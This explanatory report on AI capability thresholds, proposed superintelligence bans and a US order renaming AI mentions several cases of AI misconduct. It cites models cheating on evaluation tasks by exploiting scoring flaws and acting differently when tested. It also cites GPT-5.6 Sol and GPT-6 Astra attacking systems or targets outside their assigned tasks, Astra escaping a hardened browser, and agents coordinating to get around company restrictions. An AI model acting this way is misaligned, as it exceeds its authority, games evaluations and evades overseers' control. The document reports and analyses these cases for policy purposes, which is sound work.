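Suppose a company sets its cut-off at 70 points on a test that may be wrong by 10 points either way, and a model scores 62. If duties begin only when the company believes that a model has reached 70, this one is exempt. If they begin when the company can't rule that out, the model is covered, because its true ability might be as high as 72. The second rule lowers the effective cut-off to 60, or to 50 if the test may be wrong by 20 points.

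The lower cut-off makes sense when a missed danger does far more harm than a needless precaution, as in the earlier example of ten models. It also gives a company a reason to improve its tests, since better ones would free harmless models from precautions sooner. It lets precautions start before testing ends, which matters for a model that might do damage inside the company.

The phrase "cannot rule out" has a weakness as legal wording because, taken literally, it would cover every advanced model. OpenAI treats every test result as a lower bound, so it can never completely rule out a higher ability. In practice, the phrase must mean that the chance of a higher ability is too large to ignore, and OpenAI gave no figure for that. A statute that borrowed the phrase would have to state the required confidence or let an official decide.

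Anthropic (2026) had the same difficulty in February with its threshold for AI research. It determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". It had therefore committed to publishing a report on sabotage risk for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, which replaced that judgement with a comparison to a named older model.

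### Where measurement breaks down

The software around a model can affect its score as much as the model itself does. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which humans can solve. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two results for Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard software, which is the same for every company, and 99.9 per cent with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working context. A law that covered models scoring above 80 per cent would therefore apply to Astra only if it was tested with OpenAI's features.

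The foundation treats the lower figure as the fair comparison between companies. The higher figure would be more useful to a safety regulator, since OpenAI's own framework calls for the best available supporting software in tests of dangerous abilities. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't measure danger, but scores on tests that do can also depend on the set-up, so a legal definition would have to specify the set-up along with the score.

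Test results also depend on how testers score cheating. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. In June 2026 METR gave three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored runs in which the model cheated, and said the figures were not robust. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks, solves five honestly, fails two and cheats on three by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. Its success rate is 50 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 80 per cent if it counts as success, and 71 per cent if the tester leaves those runs out. Counting cheating as failure seems natural for a product review but is less obviously right for a security test, because finding a way around the rules is part of what testers are worried about.

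METR's current tasks also can't reliably measure the best models. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current task set, and it estimates Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours". Longer tasks are slow and expensive to create, because a skilled person has to spend days on each one to time it. If a test has only four tasks of a given length, one lucky success raises the score for that length by 25 percentage points. Regulators applying a 40-hour threshold could not use these measurements to distinguish a model just above 16 hours from one far above 40. ExploitBench has a similar limit, since a perfect score shows only that a model is at least as good as the test can measure.

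Models may also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, which can make them look safer or less capable than they are.

### Companies as their own examiners

Companies choose which dangers to test for, set the thresholds, run the tests and interpret the results, and they lose money if a model fails the tests. They can also reorganise the staff who do this work. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

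The Astra decision is the best evidence in the companies' favour. OpenAI accepted delays, extra computing costs and a restricted release to comply with a threshold it had written itself. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company has since held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, and that models now need a safety review before each new stage of use. OpenAI may also have gained publicity for Astra's power from the Critical label, but that seems a small benefit compared with the disruption.

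However, outsiders have little reason to doubt OpenAI when it reports that its model is dangerous, because the admission goes against the company's own interest. A company's finding that its model has not crossed a threshold is harder to believe. Anthropic's judgement that Mythos 5 has not crossed CB-2 may well be right, but it needs an independent check.

Outside testers can provide a check on a developer's own results. In OpenAI's tests, which ran without the usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack surrounding security systems instead of solving its assigned task in 56 per cent of runs, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model so far. The UK's AI Security Institute then tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber filters off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026), Astra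 completed an attack that nobody had requested, on simulated targets outside its task, in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two tests differ, so their results can both be true, but a reader who had seen only OpenAI's would have thought Astra much less likely than its predecessor to exceed its instructions. The Institute's result appeared on 28 September, more than three weeks after the release began.

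Companies often control when outside testing happens. OpenAI's framework provides for it if OpenAI thinks a model warrants it and testers are available. Anthropic requires an external review of a risk report when the report has significant redactions and covers a model that crosses the AI research threshold. But Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed that threshold, so if it wrongly decides that a model has not, it could also remove the requirement for a review that might catch the mistake. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can request a review in other cases and must approve the reviewers, who cannot have a financial interest in the company. Anthropic calls the arrangement an experiment because no established organisations do this work.

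The audit laws of 2026 take that choice away from companies, but slowly and in few places. Illinois will require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. The White House Accord of September 2026 also provides for outside auditors, but it is voluntary. An auditor with access to the records can find out whether a company ran the tests it promised, used the strongest version of the model and reported the scores honestly. But an audit that measures the company only against its own framework will not catch a threshold that was set too high.

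A government can set the threshold itself, as in the June 2026 order, which uses a classified cyber benchmark. Secrecy makes it harder for a developer to train a model specifically for the benchmark, but it also prevents independent researchers from checking whether the benchmark measures the right ability. They can at least try to check this for the thresholds that OpenAI and Anthropic publish.

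## Bills and treaties that would ban superintelligence

Companies that write their own capability thresholds can change them, and they decide whether a model has crossed one. A legal ban would take that decision away from them, so its definition has to withstand a challenge from a developer. Four texts published since autumn 2025 would ban superintelligence or the work that leads to it. A fifth text, a Senate bill, would require only testing, but it defines superintelligence in more detail than most of the others.

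### Five texts

The Statement on Superintelligence (October 2025) is an open letter whose signatories include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary of an earlier bill, quotes the Statement's central demand for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported building it. The Statement's introduction describes superintelligence as AI that would significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, which is almost as demanding as Good's 1965 definition. This description is adequate for an open letter because no court will have to apply it.

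Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced S. 2938 on 29 September 2025. The bill's text, in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), defines artificial superintelligence as AI that has, or "can easily be modified" to have, all three of the characteristics it lists.

1. It can work autonomously and effectively "for long stretches of time in open-ended environments", in pursuit of broad objectives.
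2. It can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "most domains or tasks", including decision-making, learning and adaptive behaviour.
3. It can potentially change or improve itself in ways that "could plausibly circumvent human control or oversight", and the resulting danger to humanity is large and "unprecedented".

S. 2938 would require anyone who develops a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy before deploying it, and to supply the code, training data and parameters on request. The fine for breaking these rules would be at least $1 million a day. The bill would not ban superintelligence. The programme would use the bill's definition of superintelligence to tell Congress how close the tested models were to it, and to propose responses, which could include nationalisation. Vague wording in the definition would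 do limited damage, because the immediate result of misclassifying a model would be a misleading report.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would permanently ban artificial superintelligence. It defines this as any system that exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity, for instance by overthrowing the federal government.

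The United Kingdom's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill would cover systems based on their power to neutralise or circumvent human authorities, which a system could have without outperforming people at most tasks. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports that ControlAI, a non-profit that warns of human extinction, drafted the bill and that the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it.

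In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, published a draft international agreement that relies mainly on compute limits. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold, and track AI chips to check compliance. The draft would also prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence. Inspectors would need judgement to enforce this prohibition, because the same improved training algorithm can be used to build a translation program or a superintelligence.

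| Text | Test | Conditions needed | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks | The only one | Call for a ban that could later end |
| S. 2938 | Long autonomous work; human-level ability in most domains; possible self-modification beyond human control | All three | Reports to Congress; the testing duty depends on compute |
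| Sanders-Casar bill | Exceeds humans in most domains; can destroy or disempower humanity | Either | Permanent ban, with prison sentences |
| UK bill | Power to neutralise or circumvent human authorities | The central one | Ban on development |
| MIRI draft | More than 10²⁴ training operations | The main one | Ban on the training run |

Whether a definition joins its conditions with "and" or "or" matters a great deal when officials are unsure whether a model meets them. Suppose an official gives a model a 50 per cent chance of meeting each condition, and the conditions are independent. The model then has a 12.5 per cent chance of meeting all three conditions in S. 2938, but a 75 per cent chance of meeting at least one of the two in the Sanders-Casar bill. In reality the conditions are not independent, since a system able to overthrow a government would probably be good at most other things,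 but the difference would still be large.

### The wording that Sanders and Casar introduced

Two versions of the Sanders-Casar definition are in circulation because the wording changed before they introduced the bill. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar from 3 September 2026, covers systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks". Their press release of 23 September, the day they introduced the bill, describes AI that "exceeds" human performance across "most domains". Orlando Advocate reprints the release in *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, and Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, gives the same account of the bill's text. The later reports are therefore right about the introduced bill, and the summary describes an earlier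 draft.

Both changes narrow the definition. Suppose officials divide cognitive work into ten domains, and a model does better than people in four, equally well in three and worse in three.

| Wording | Domains that count | Does the model meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| "Match or exceed" across "a broad range" (3 September summary) | 7 of 10 | Yes |
| "Match or exceed" across "most" (second condition of S. 2938) | 7 of 10 | Yes |
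| "Exceeds" across "most" (23 September release) | 4 of 10 | No |

A system that only equals people is therefore not a superintelligence under the first condition of the introduced bill. Sanders and Casar announced their plan on the day OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. Under the summary's wording, he would have come close to admitting that OpenAI had built a banned system. His remark does not have that implication under the introduced wording, although human-level AI could still meet the second condition or fall under the bill's separate ban on precursors.

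The reported compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations applies to a different part of the bill, a temporary pause on "advanced" AI. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House version would bar anyone from training, modifying or fine-tuning a model above the threshold, or deploying one that was not already released. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written its safety rules. The department's secretary would adjust the threshold every year. Under S. 2938, by contrast, the Energy Secretary can propose a new definition of the covered models, but it takes effect only if Congress passes a joint resolution.

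Training compute doesn't affect whether a system is a superintelligence under the Sanders-Casar bill. A model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ operations would fall below the threshold for the pause, but the ban would still apply if the model met either condition. The pause would cover some fairly old models, such as Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, which is well above the threshold. A hospital fine-tuning it to summarise patients' notes would have to stop unless the bill exempted such work. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he hoped AI would lead to medical breakthroughs, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

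### Applying the definitions to GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra was one of the strongest models of autumn 2026. It scored 97.6 per cent on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of 43 very hard mathematics problems. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026), it then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. It is also very good at hacking, but with the standard software it scored only 62.7 per cent on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles, all of which humans can solve.

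The table applies each condition to Astra.

| Condition | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Statement: outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks | Unmet | Superiority in mathematics and hacking is far from superiority at nearly everything |
| S. 2938, first: long autonomous work | Undecidable | "Long" has no figure attached |
| S. 2938, second: matches humans in most domains | Undecidable, perhaps met | Depends on which humans and which domains |
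| S. 2938, third: possible self-modification beyond control | Undecidable | A possibility is enough, but the risk must be "unprecedented" |
| Sanders-Casar, first: exceeds humans in most domains | Undecidable | Depends on which humans and which domains |
| Sanders-Casar, second: can destroy or disempower humanity | Undecidable | No public evidence that it can, and no test that could rule it out |
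| Sanders-Casar precursors: any one trait | Probably met | Astra can break into well-defended systems |
| UK bill: can neutralise or circumvent human authorities | Undecidable | Depends on what counts as an authority and as circumventing it |
| MIRI draft: more than 10²⁴ operations | Almost certainly met | Leading models passed this level years ago |

The comparison with humans can't be decided, for the same reasons that most comparative definitions are hard to apply. Astra is probably better than an ordinary adult without a computer at mathematics, programming, translation and factual recall. If a court divided cognitive work into domains like these, Astra might exceed humans in most of them. A court that compared Astra with the best specialist in each field would need hundreds of results that nobody has published. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national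 emergency'* makes the related point that regulators would have to decide when improvements across enough different abilities become unacceptable.

"Long stretches of time" in S. 2938 could mean a working day or a year. The best public evidence of autonomy is from July 2026, when more than 1,000 OpenAI agents exchanged tens of thousands of messages and coordinated to get around the company's restrictions, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. Those agents did not use Astra, but their behavior makes it easier to believe that a newer model could meet the condition. The bill's third condition includes the words "potentially" and "could plausibly", so an official could apply it to almost any model that writes good code and has access to its own software.

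Testers cannot let a model try to overthrow a government. They can test whether it can do parts of the task, such as breaking into computers or persuading officials, but success would also depend on the model's access to money, machines and helpers, and on how well the government defended itself. The UK bill raises the same problem if the authorities it refers to are only governments and courts. If they also include a company's own security staff, the agents of July 2026 might already have circumvented them.

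The result is clearer under the precursor test. Astra has broken out of a hardened browser and, in simulations, attacked targets nobody had asked it to attack. If unauthorised hacking is one of the listed traits, as press accounts indicate, the Sanders-Casar bill would probably ban Astra without anyone having to decide whether it is a superintelligence.

Another trait is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The best figures on this are for Anthropic's Claude models. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. People supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. By this measure, Claude automates part of the research process but not all of it, and the quoted wording of the trait does not make clear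 whether partial automation is enough.

METR's outside estimate in November, as reported in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), was that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the acceleration came from using AI in research. If the pace doubled and AI accounts for more than half of the increase, AI alone raised the pace by over 50 per cent. A court could reasonably call that great or merely considerable. Reason points out, though, that the word "automate" has no adverb whose meaning could be disputed in this way.

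### A crime with an uncertain boundary

Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that certain company decision-makers, and unaffiliated individuals, could go to prison for up to 20 years if they recklessly broke the Sanders-Casar law. Employees without decision-making power would face a ten-year ban from the AI industry. A company could forfeit its assets and lose its permission to operate. Sanders and Casar call ending a company the "corporate death penalty" and say the prison terms resemble those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Inspectors can identify bomb-grade uranium by measuring it, but there is no comparable measurement for superintelligence.

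US courts strike down criminal laws that are too vague. In *Kolender v. Lawson* (1983), the Supreme Court said that a criminal law must be clear enough for ordinary people to understand what it forbids, and must not encourage police and prosecutors to enforce it arbitrarily. Courts accept less vagueness in criminal laws than in civil ones because the consequences of a mistake are worse.

Because the phrase "exceeds human cognitive performance" does not specify which humans, two prosecutors could compare the same test results for Astra with different people and reach opposite conclusions about whether its developers had committed a crime. The engineers who trained Astra could not have known which comparison to use. A government could also prosecute a company that had criticised it but not a rival with an equally capable model.

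*Johnson v. United States* (2015) may be the closest precedent for the bill's precursor clause, which concerns any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The case involved a federal law that raised the prison sentence for illegal gun possession from at most ten years to at least 15 for people with three earlier convictions for certain crimes. One clause counted crimes that presented "a serious potential risk of physical injury". The Supreme Court struck down that clause because judges had to estimate the risk in an imagined typical case and then decide how much risk was enough. Under the bill, a judge would have to estimate how likely a characteristic was to lead to superintelligence, which nobody has built, and then decide what likelihood was enough. A list of specific characteristics largely avoids this problem if only the listed ones count.

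The recklessness requirement partly protects defendants. In criminal law, someone is usually reckless if she knows of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and ignores it, so a programmer with no idea that her model might be illegal would not be guilty. *Reason* objects that the bill punishes reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Covering both makes sense, because an executive is unlikely to announce that she intends to build a banned system, and a law limited to intent would reward her for not asking what her model could do.

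An executive could well be reckless if her staff tell her the next model has a 10 per cent chance of exceeding humans at most tasks, she trains it anyway, and it does exceed them. But her staff can estimate that chance only if they know what the law means by "humans" and "most tasks". A recklessness standard can cover developers who are unsure what a model will be able to do, but it helps little when they are unsure which abilities are illegal.

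A licensing system would help more. Roll Call reports that companies would submit their plans to the new department before developing an AI system and need its final approval before deploying it publicly. Courts tolerate more vagueness when a business can ask an agency what the law requires, and a company with written approval would have a strong defence. Licensing would help people outside the scheme less. The bill also forbids possessing an AI system with a precursor trait, so someone who had downloaded GLM-5.3, the open-weight model that can attack Firefox, might commit a crime by keeping it.

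A court might also uphold the ban by limiting it to clear cases. The Supreme Court did this in *Skilling v. United States* (2010), when it limited a fraud law to bribes and kickbacks. The clear case here would be a machine like the one Good described, which surpasses everyone at everything. That reading would give defendants fair notice, but the ban would then apply only after someone had built the kind of machine its sponsors want to prevent.

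### Regulating the precursors

Sanders and Casar try to solve this problem by banning systems that show early signs of superintelligence. The Senate bill, as quoted by Reason, defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as one that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. It would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays any of them, and using a system only inside a company would count as deployment.

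The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Roll Call also lists helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying its own functions. HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*, a Hong Kong news report, adds evading shutdown commands and launching unauthorised cyberattacks.

These traits are easier to test for than superintelligence. A prosecutor would only have to prove that a model could, for example, break into a protected computer. OpenAI and Anthropic already have capability thresholds for weapons and AI research, and OpenAI has one for hacking. Regulators could also act before a developer built a superintelligence, as Schuett recommended for AGI in 2019.

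The trait concerning AI research has no numerical threshold, so "greatly accelerate" could mean a fivefold acceleration, as in OpenAI's Critical level, a doubling, as in Anthropic's policy, or something smaller. Some of the other traits cover trivial systems if a court reads the short descriptions literally. A poker program deceives humans when it bluffs, and a program that updates its own settings modifies its own functions. The bill's full wording may be narrower than these summaries, but a drafter would have to take care to exclude such cases.

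The main objection is that the precursor ban would apply to AI already in use. Reason bases this objection on the sponsors' press release, which says that AI models can already "circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". By that description, the leading companies' current models have at least two of the six traits. Such a list may cover many models. By the earlier arithmetic, a model with an even chance of having each of six independent traits has a 98 per cent chance of having at least one.

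The sponsors may well intend this. Casar said that the bill would "immediately halt" dangerous capabilities, including AI's capacity to develop new AI in place of humans. In that case, the bill's most immediate effect would be to ban existing models, and its definition of superintelligence would matter much less than its title suggests. A legislator who voted for the bill only to stop future superintelligence would be voting for a much wider prohibition.

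A developer might keep its model by removing the trait, since the sponsors want the new department to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. Removing hacking ability would be difficult, because finding security flaws to repair them takes much the same skill as finding them to attack. Adding safeguards is easier, and in OpenAI's tests Astra refused most requests for forbidden cyber work. When writing rules for the bill, the department would have to decide early whether a model "displays" the trait if it has an ability but usually refuses to use it. That decision could determine whether developers can keep most leading models.

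Casar has since suggested a narrower law. In November he told a podcast that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI, should be a priority in the new Congress and might attract Republican votes. Asked how it would work, he referred to the existing bill. Reason notes that "recursive self-improvement" appears only once in that bill, without a definition. A skinny bill would have to define the term. It would also have to distinguish recursive self-improvement from the ordinary use of AI to write code, unless it was meant to ban both.

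Dario Amodei's proposal of 30 November would allow some of the same activity but slow it down. Companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. An official can count days easily, but would still have to identify which models the wait applies to.

### Arguments for and against a ban

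Sanders mainly argues that the companies admit they don't fully understand or control what they are building, so society should not let them make it more powerful. His office cites the July incident and incidents at Anthropic and Meta, and adds that researchers have used AI to create new viruses. He also notes that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic promised to stop or delay development if their safeguards fell behind, and says none has taken "meaningful steps" to keep these promises. This goes too far in OpenAI's case, since by then it had paused some training and some of its work with Astra. But OpenAI chose when to pause and resume, which supports Casar's point that no other industry regulates itself according to its own risk tolerance.

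Some of the companies' staff agree with the sponsors. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thinks superintelligence could turn out either very well or very badly and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking only for himself, considers an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome on the current path. Their support is evidence that some people who know the technology well share the sponsors' concern, but it is little help in judging whether the bill's wording would work.

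Reason, a libertarian magazine, opposes the bill because it would ban systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. The magazine also mocks the idea that saving humanity requires a new Cabinet department. The first objection would also apply to laws against possessing explosives or nerve gas, which few people want to repeal. It is stronger against bans based on a trait such as deception, which many harmless programs share.

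Amodei argues that stopping or pausing AI is "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks that democracies must not let authoritarian states build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that people can build AI safely, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. His first point repeats the race argument, which is strongest against a ban in one country. Sanders accepts that the United States would eventually need China's cooperation, and compares the task to Ronald Reagan's nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev. The bill would make it US policy to seek international agreements, but the domestic ban and pause would not depend on them. Casar said that some people, including some in the industry, had objected to a compulsory pause without such an agreement.

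Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the Alliance for Secure AI, shares the sponsors' fear of superintelligence but declined to endorse the bill. He told Roll Call that "a more measured approach is necessary" and has called for an enforceable, verifiable deal between Trump and Xi.

Critics of Amodei's plan offer an argument for a ban that doesn't depend on anyone's motives. According to Common Dreams, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project think that regulating models case by case is bound to fail, because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine how dangerous a model might become. If they are right, officials would sometimes certify a dangerous model as safe. But officials also couldn't reliably apply the Sanders-Casar definition, which depends on whether a model could disempower humanity. Westover and Sheffield's argument better supports a compute limit like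 MIRI's, which requires no such judgement, although such a limit would also stop many harmless projects and miss dangerous models that developers trained more efficiently.

### Status in December 2026

None of the five texts is law. Sanders introduced S. 5493 on 23 September, and the Senate referred it to its commerce committee. Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, a day later, and it went to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. Both bills were still in committee in the autumn and will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

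The Democrats won control of both chambers on 3 November. The next day Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the bill's original supporters, urged her party to put a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence at the top of its agenda from the first day. Sanders intends to revive the bill in January, according to TechRadar, and on 30 November Casar repeated his call for a ban. President Trump could veto the bill, and Congress would then need a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override him. In September he told the United Nations that his government would encourage AI, "not rein it in", as Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports.

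S. 2938 had made no progress by June 2026, when LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* listed its referral to the commerce committee in September 2025 as the latest action. It will lapse at the same time as the Sanders-Casar bills. The UK bill is a private member's bill, and few of these become law because Parliament gives them little time. MIRI acknowledges that the political will for its international agreement does not yet exist. The Statement on Superintelligence is an open letter and has no legal force.

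## The US order renaming artificial intelligence

Six days after Senator Sanders introduced his bill to ban superintelligence, President Trump ordered the executive branch to call all artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence". The order's term covers software that most people use every day, but it sounds identical to the bill's term for a machine that nobody has built.

### From an online poll to an executive order

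Trump had wanted a new name for more than a year. The New Republic's *Trump Explains His Main Issue With AI* quotes him telling a Washington summit in July 2025 that he couldn't stand the word "artificial". He added "I actually mean that" when people laughed.

On 19 September 2026, Trump asked his Truth Social followers to choose Superior Intelligence, Extreme Intelligence or Supreme Intelligence as a new name for artificial intelligence. He called the existing name "inaccurate, and very ineloquent", according to Anews' *Trump opens poll proposing renaming artificial intelligence* (2026). Some religious supporters objected that only God is a supreme intelligence. Trump dropped "Supreme" the next day, though he blamed its poor showing on the Supreme Court. He then began a new vote between the other two names. "Superior" was slightly ahead after an hour, according to Raw Story's *Trump scrambles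 to fix 'supreme' poll as MAGA melts down* (2026).

Neither poll offered "Super Intelligence", the name Trump announced at the United Nations on 22 September. He told the General Assembly that all United States documents would change to the new term, and that he hoped the world's would too. "Let's see if I have any power," he added, as quoted in The Western Journal's *Trump Attempts to Officially Give AI a New 'Much More Accurate' Name* (2026). A week later, he signed Executive Order 14434, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence". It appeared in the Federal Register on 2 October (91 Fed. Reg. 63129), according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026).

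### What the order does in law

Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* reprints the full order. Federal departments and agencies must use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in official correspondence, public communications, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents, "to the maximum extent permitted by law". They don't have to rewrite earlier regulations, presidential actions, contracts or grants. The June 2026 order on frontier models therefore keeps its original wording, and its classified benchmark covers the same models as before.

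For now, Super Intelligence has the same meaning as AI in the 2021 definition in 15 U.S.C. 9401(3), unless another law provides otherwise. Arnold & Porter note that the order changes no statute, puts no obligations on private parties and contains no penalties. The order does much less than Trump promised at the United Nations, because only Congress can change the wording of a statute. A later president could withdraw the order without asking Congress.

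Under the order, the executive branch "will not acknowledge the usage" of the old terms "in any applicable setting". Read literally, this might let an agency ignore a company's letter that uses them, but agencies must also carry out the order consistently with other law. If a statute requires an agency to decide an application, the agency could hardly refuse because the applicant wrote "AI". Arnold & Porter still advises companies to choose their words carefully in proposals and filings, and suggests keeping the original terms when citing existing laws or contracts. According to a legal analysis published by Mondaq, companies that track federal rules may miss a new one because it never mentions "artificial intelligence".

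Agencies began to comply within days. *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*, by the law firm Wiley in Mondaq, reports that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops voluntary AI standards, posted a notice that it "is working to update its communications". The Tamil newspaper Maalaimalar's *ஏஐ-க்கு விடைகொடுத்து எஸ்ஐ-க்கு வரவேற்பா?* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other senior officials use "SI". The name also appears in the titles of the Super Intelligence Force and the US dialogue with China.

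A second order of 29 September set up America.gov, a website where people can ask questions about federal services. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports that the site runs on Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. The order requires any "Super Intelligence" used in connection with the site to be "accurate, reliable, and transparent". Executive Order 14434 defines the term only "for purposes of this order", so officials who attach duties to it elsewhere would be wise to repeat the definition or refer to it.

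### The spam filter

An email filter can learn from the messages its users mark as junk. If half of all messages are junk, and the word "prize" appears in 40 per cent of junk messages but only 1 per cent of genuine ones, the filter calculates that a new message containing the word has a 40 in 41 chance, or about 98 per cent, of being junk. It then moves the message out of the inbox.

The filter fits the statutory definition of AI. It is a machine-based system, people set its objective, and it uses automated analysis to turn past messages into a model. Its predictions influence a virtual environment, the inbox. Under the order, the filter is therefore Super Intelligence. A list of blocked senders typed by hand probably isn't, because the program builds no model from the messages it receives.

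No proposed ban would treat the filter as a superintelligence. It does one narrow task, cannot overpower a government, and needs a tiny fraction of the 10²⁴ operations in MIRI's draft agreement. Because the filter updates itself, a court that read the Sanders-Casar list very literally might count it as a precursor to superintelligence.

| System | Super Intelligence under the order? | Superintelligence under the Sanders-Casar bill? |
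|---|---|---|
| Hand-typed list of blocked senders | Probably not | No |
| Spam filter that learns | Yes | No |
| GPT-6 Astra | Yes | Undecidable |
| The machine that Good described in 1965 | Yes | Yes |

The order's term covers all of the last three systems, although the debate about a ban is about the differences between them. If an agency announces that it will use Super Intelligence to screen its email, someone who has read Bostrom may be alarmed by an ordinary spam filter. The opposite mistake is more serious. If an official warns that a company is close to building superintelligence, people who have learned the government's term may think of a product they already own. A pollster who asks by telephone whether the government should ban superintelligence can't know which meaning each person has in mind.

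Trump uses the term even more loosely. In a post reported by RadarOnline's *Donald Trump Declares He's '100 Percent in Favor of Super Intelligence'* (2026), he promised to work with states that want to become rich "by having them", where "them" appears to mean data centres.

### If Congress adopted the term

The order gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a statutory definition of Super Intelligence. He also had to assess whether the new definition should modify, expand or replace the definition of AI, and to list the changes other statutes would need. The order does not require him or the president to publish the proposal, and there appears to be no public report that Kratsios delivered it.

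His instructions are hard to reconcile with the order's current definition, which covers all AI. The new definition must reflect the capabilities described in the order's opening section, which is about "today's frontier systems" that "do much more than imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence". A definition based on this passage could exclude spam filters, which automate only one such aspect, sorting email. Super Intelligence would then mean something close to frontier AI, and agencies would need another name for the remaining AI, because they would have stopped using the term "artificial intelligence".

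Frontier models already fit the statutory definition, so expanding it to include frontier technologies, which Wiley expects may happen instead, would add little. The table shows what would follow from four choices open to Congress.

| What Congress might do | Is the spam filter Super Intelligence? | Effect on laws that rely on the definition of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Change the name and keep the definition | Yes | None |
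| Replace the definition with a narrower one | Probably not | They could stop covering ordinary AI |
| Replace it with a wider one | Yes | They could cover more software |
| Define Super Intelligence separately and keep "AI" | Depends on the new wording | None until Congress uses the new term in them |

A narrower replacement definition could do the most unintended damage. Wiley points out that agencies have used the existing definition in contract requirements, reporting obligations and grant programmes. A contractor that must report its use of AI might no longer have to mention a simple program that ranks job applicants, even though Congress had not meant to exempt it.

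The effect would also depend on how each law refers to the definition. In *Jam v. International Finance Corp.* (2019), the Supreme Court explained that a statute citing another by section number normally adopts the text as it stood when Congress passed the citing law. So some older laws might keep the old meaning of AI unless Congress amended them too. That would explain why the order calls for a list of conforming amendments.

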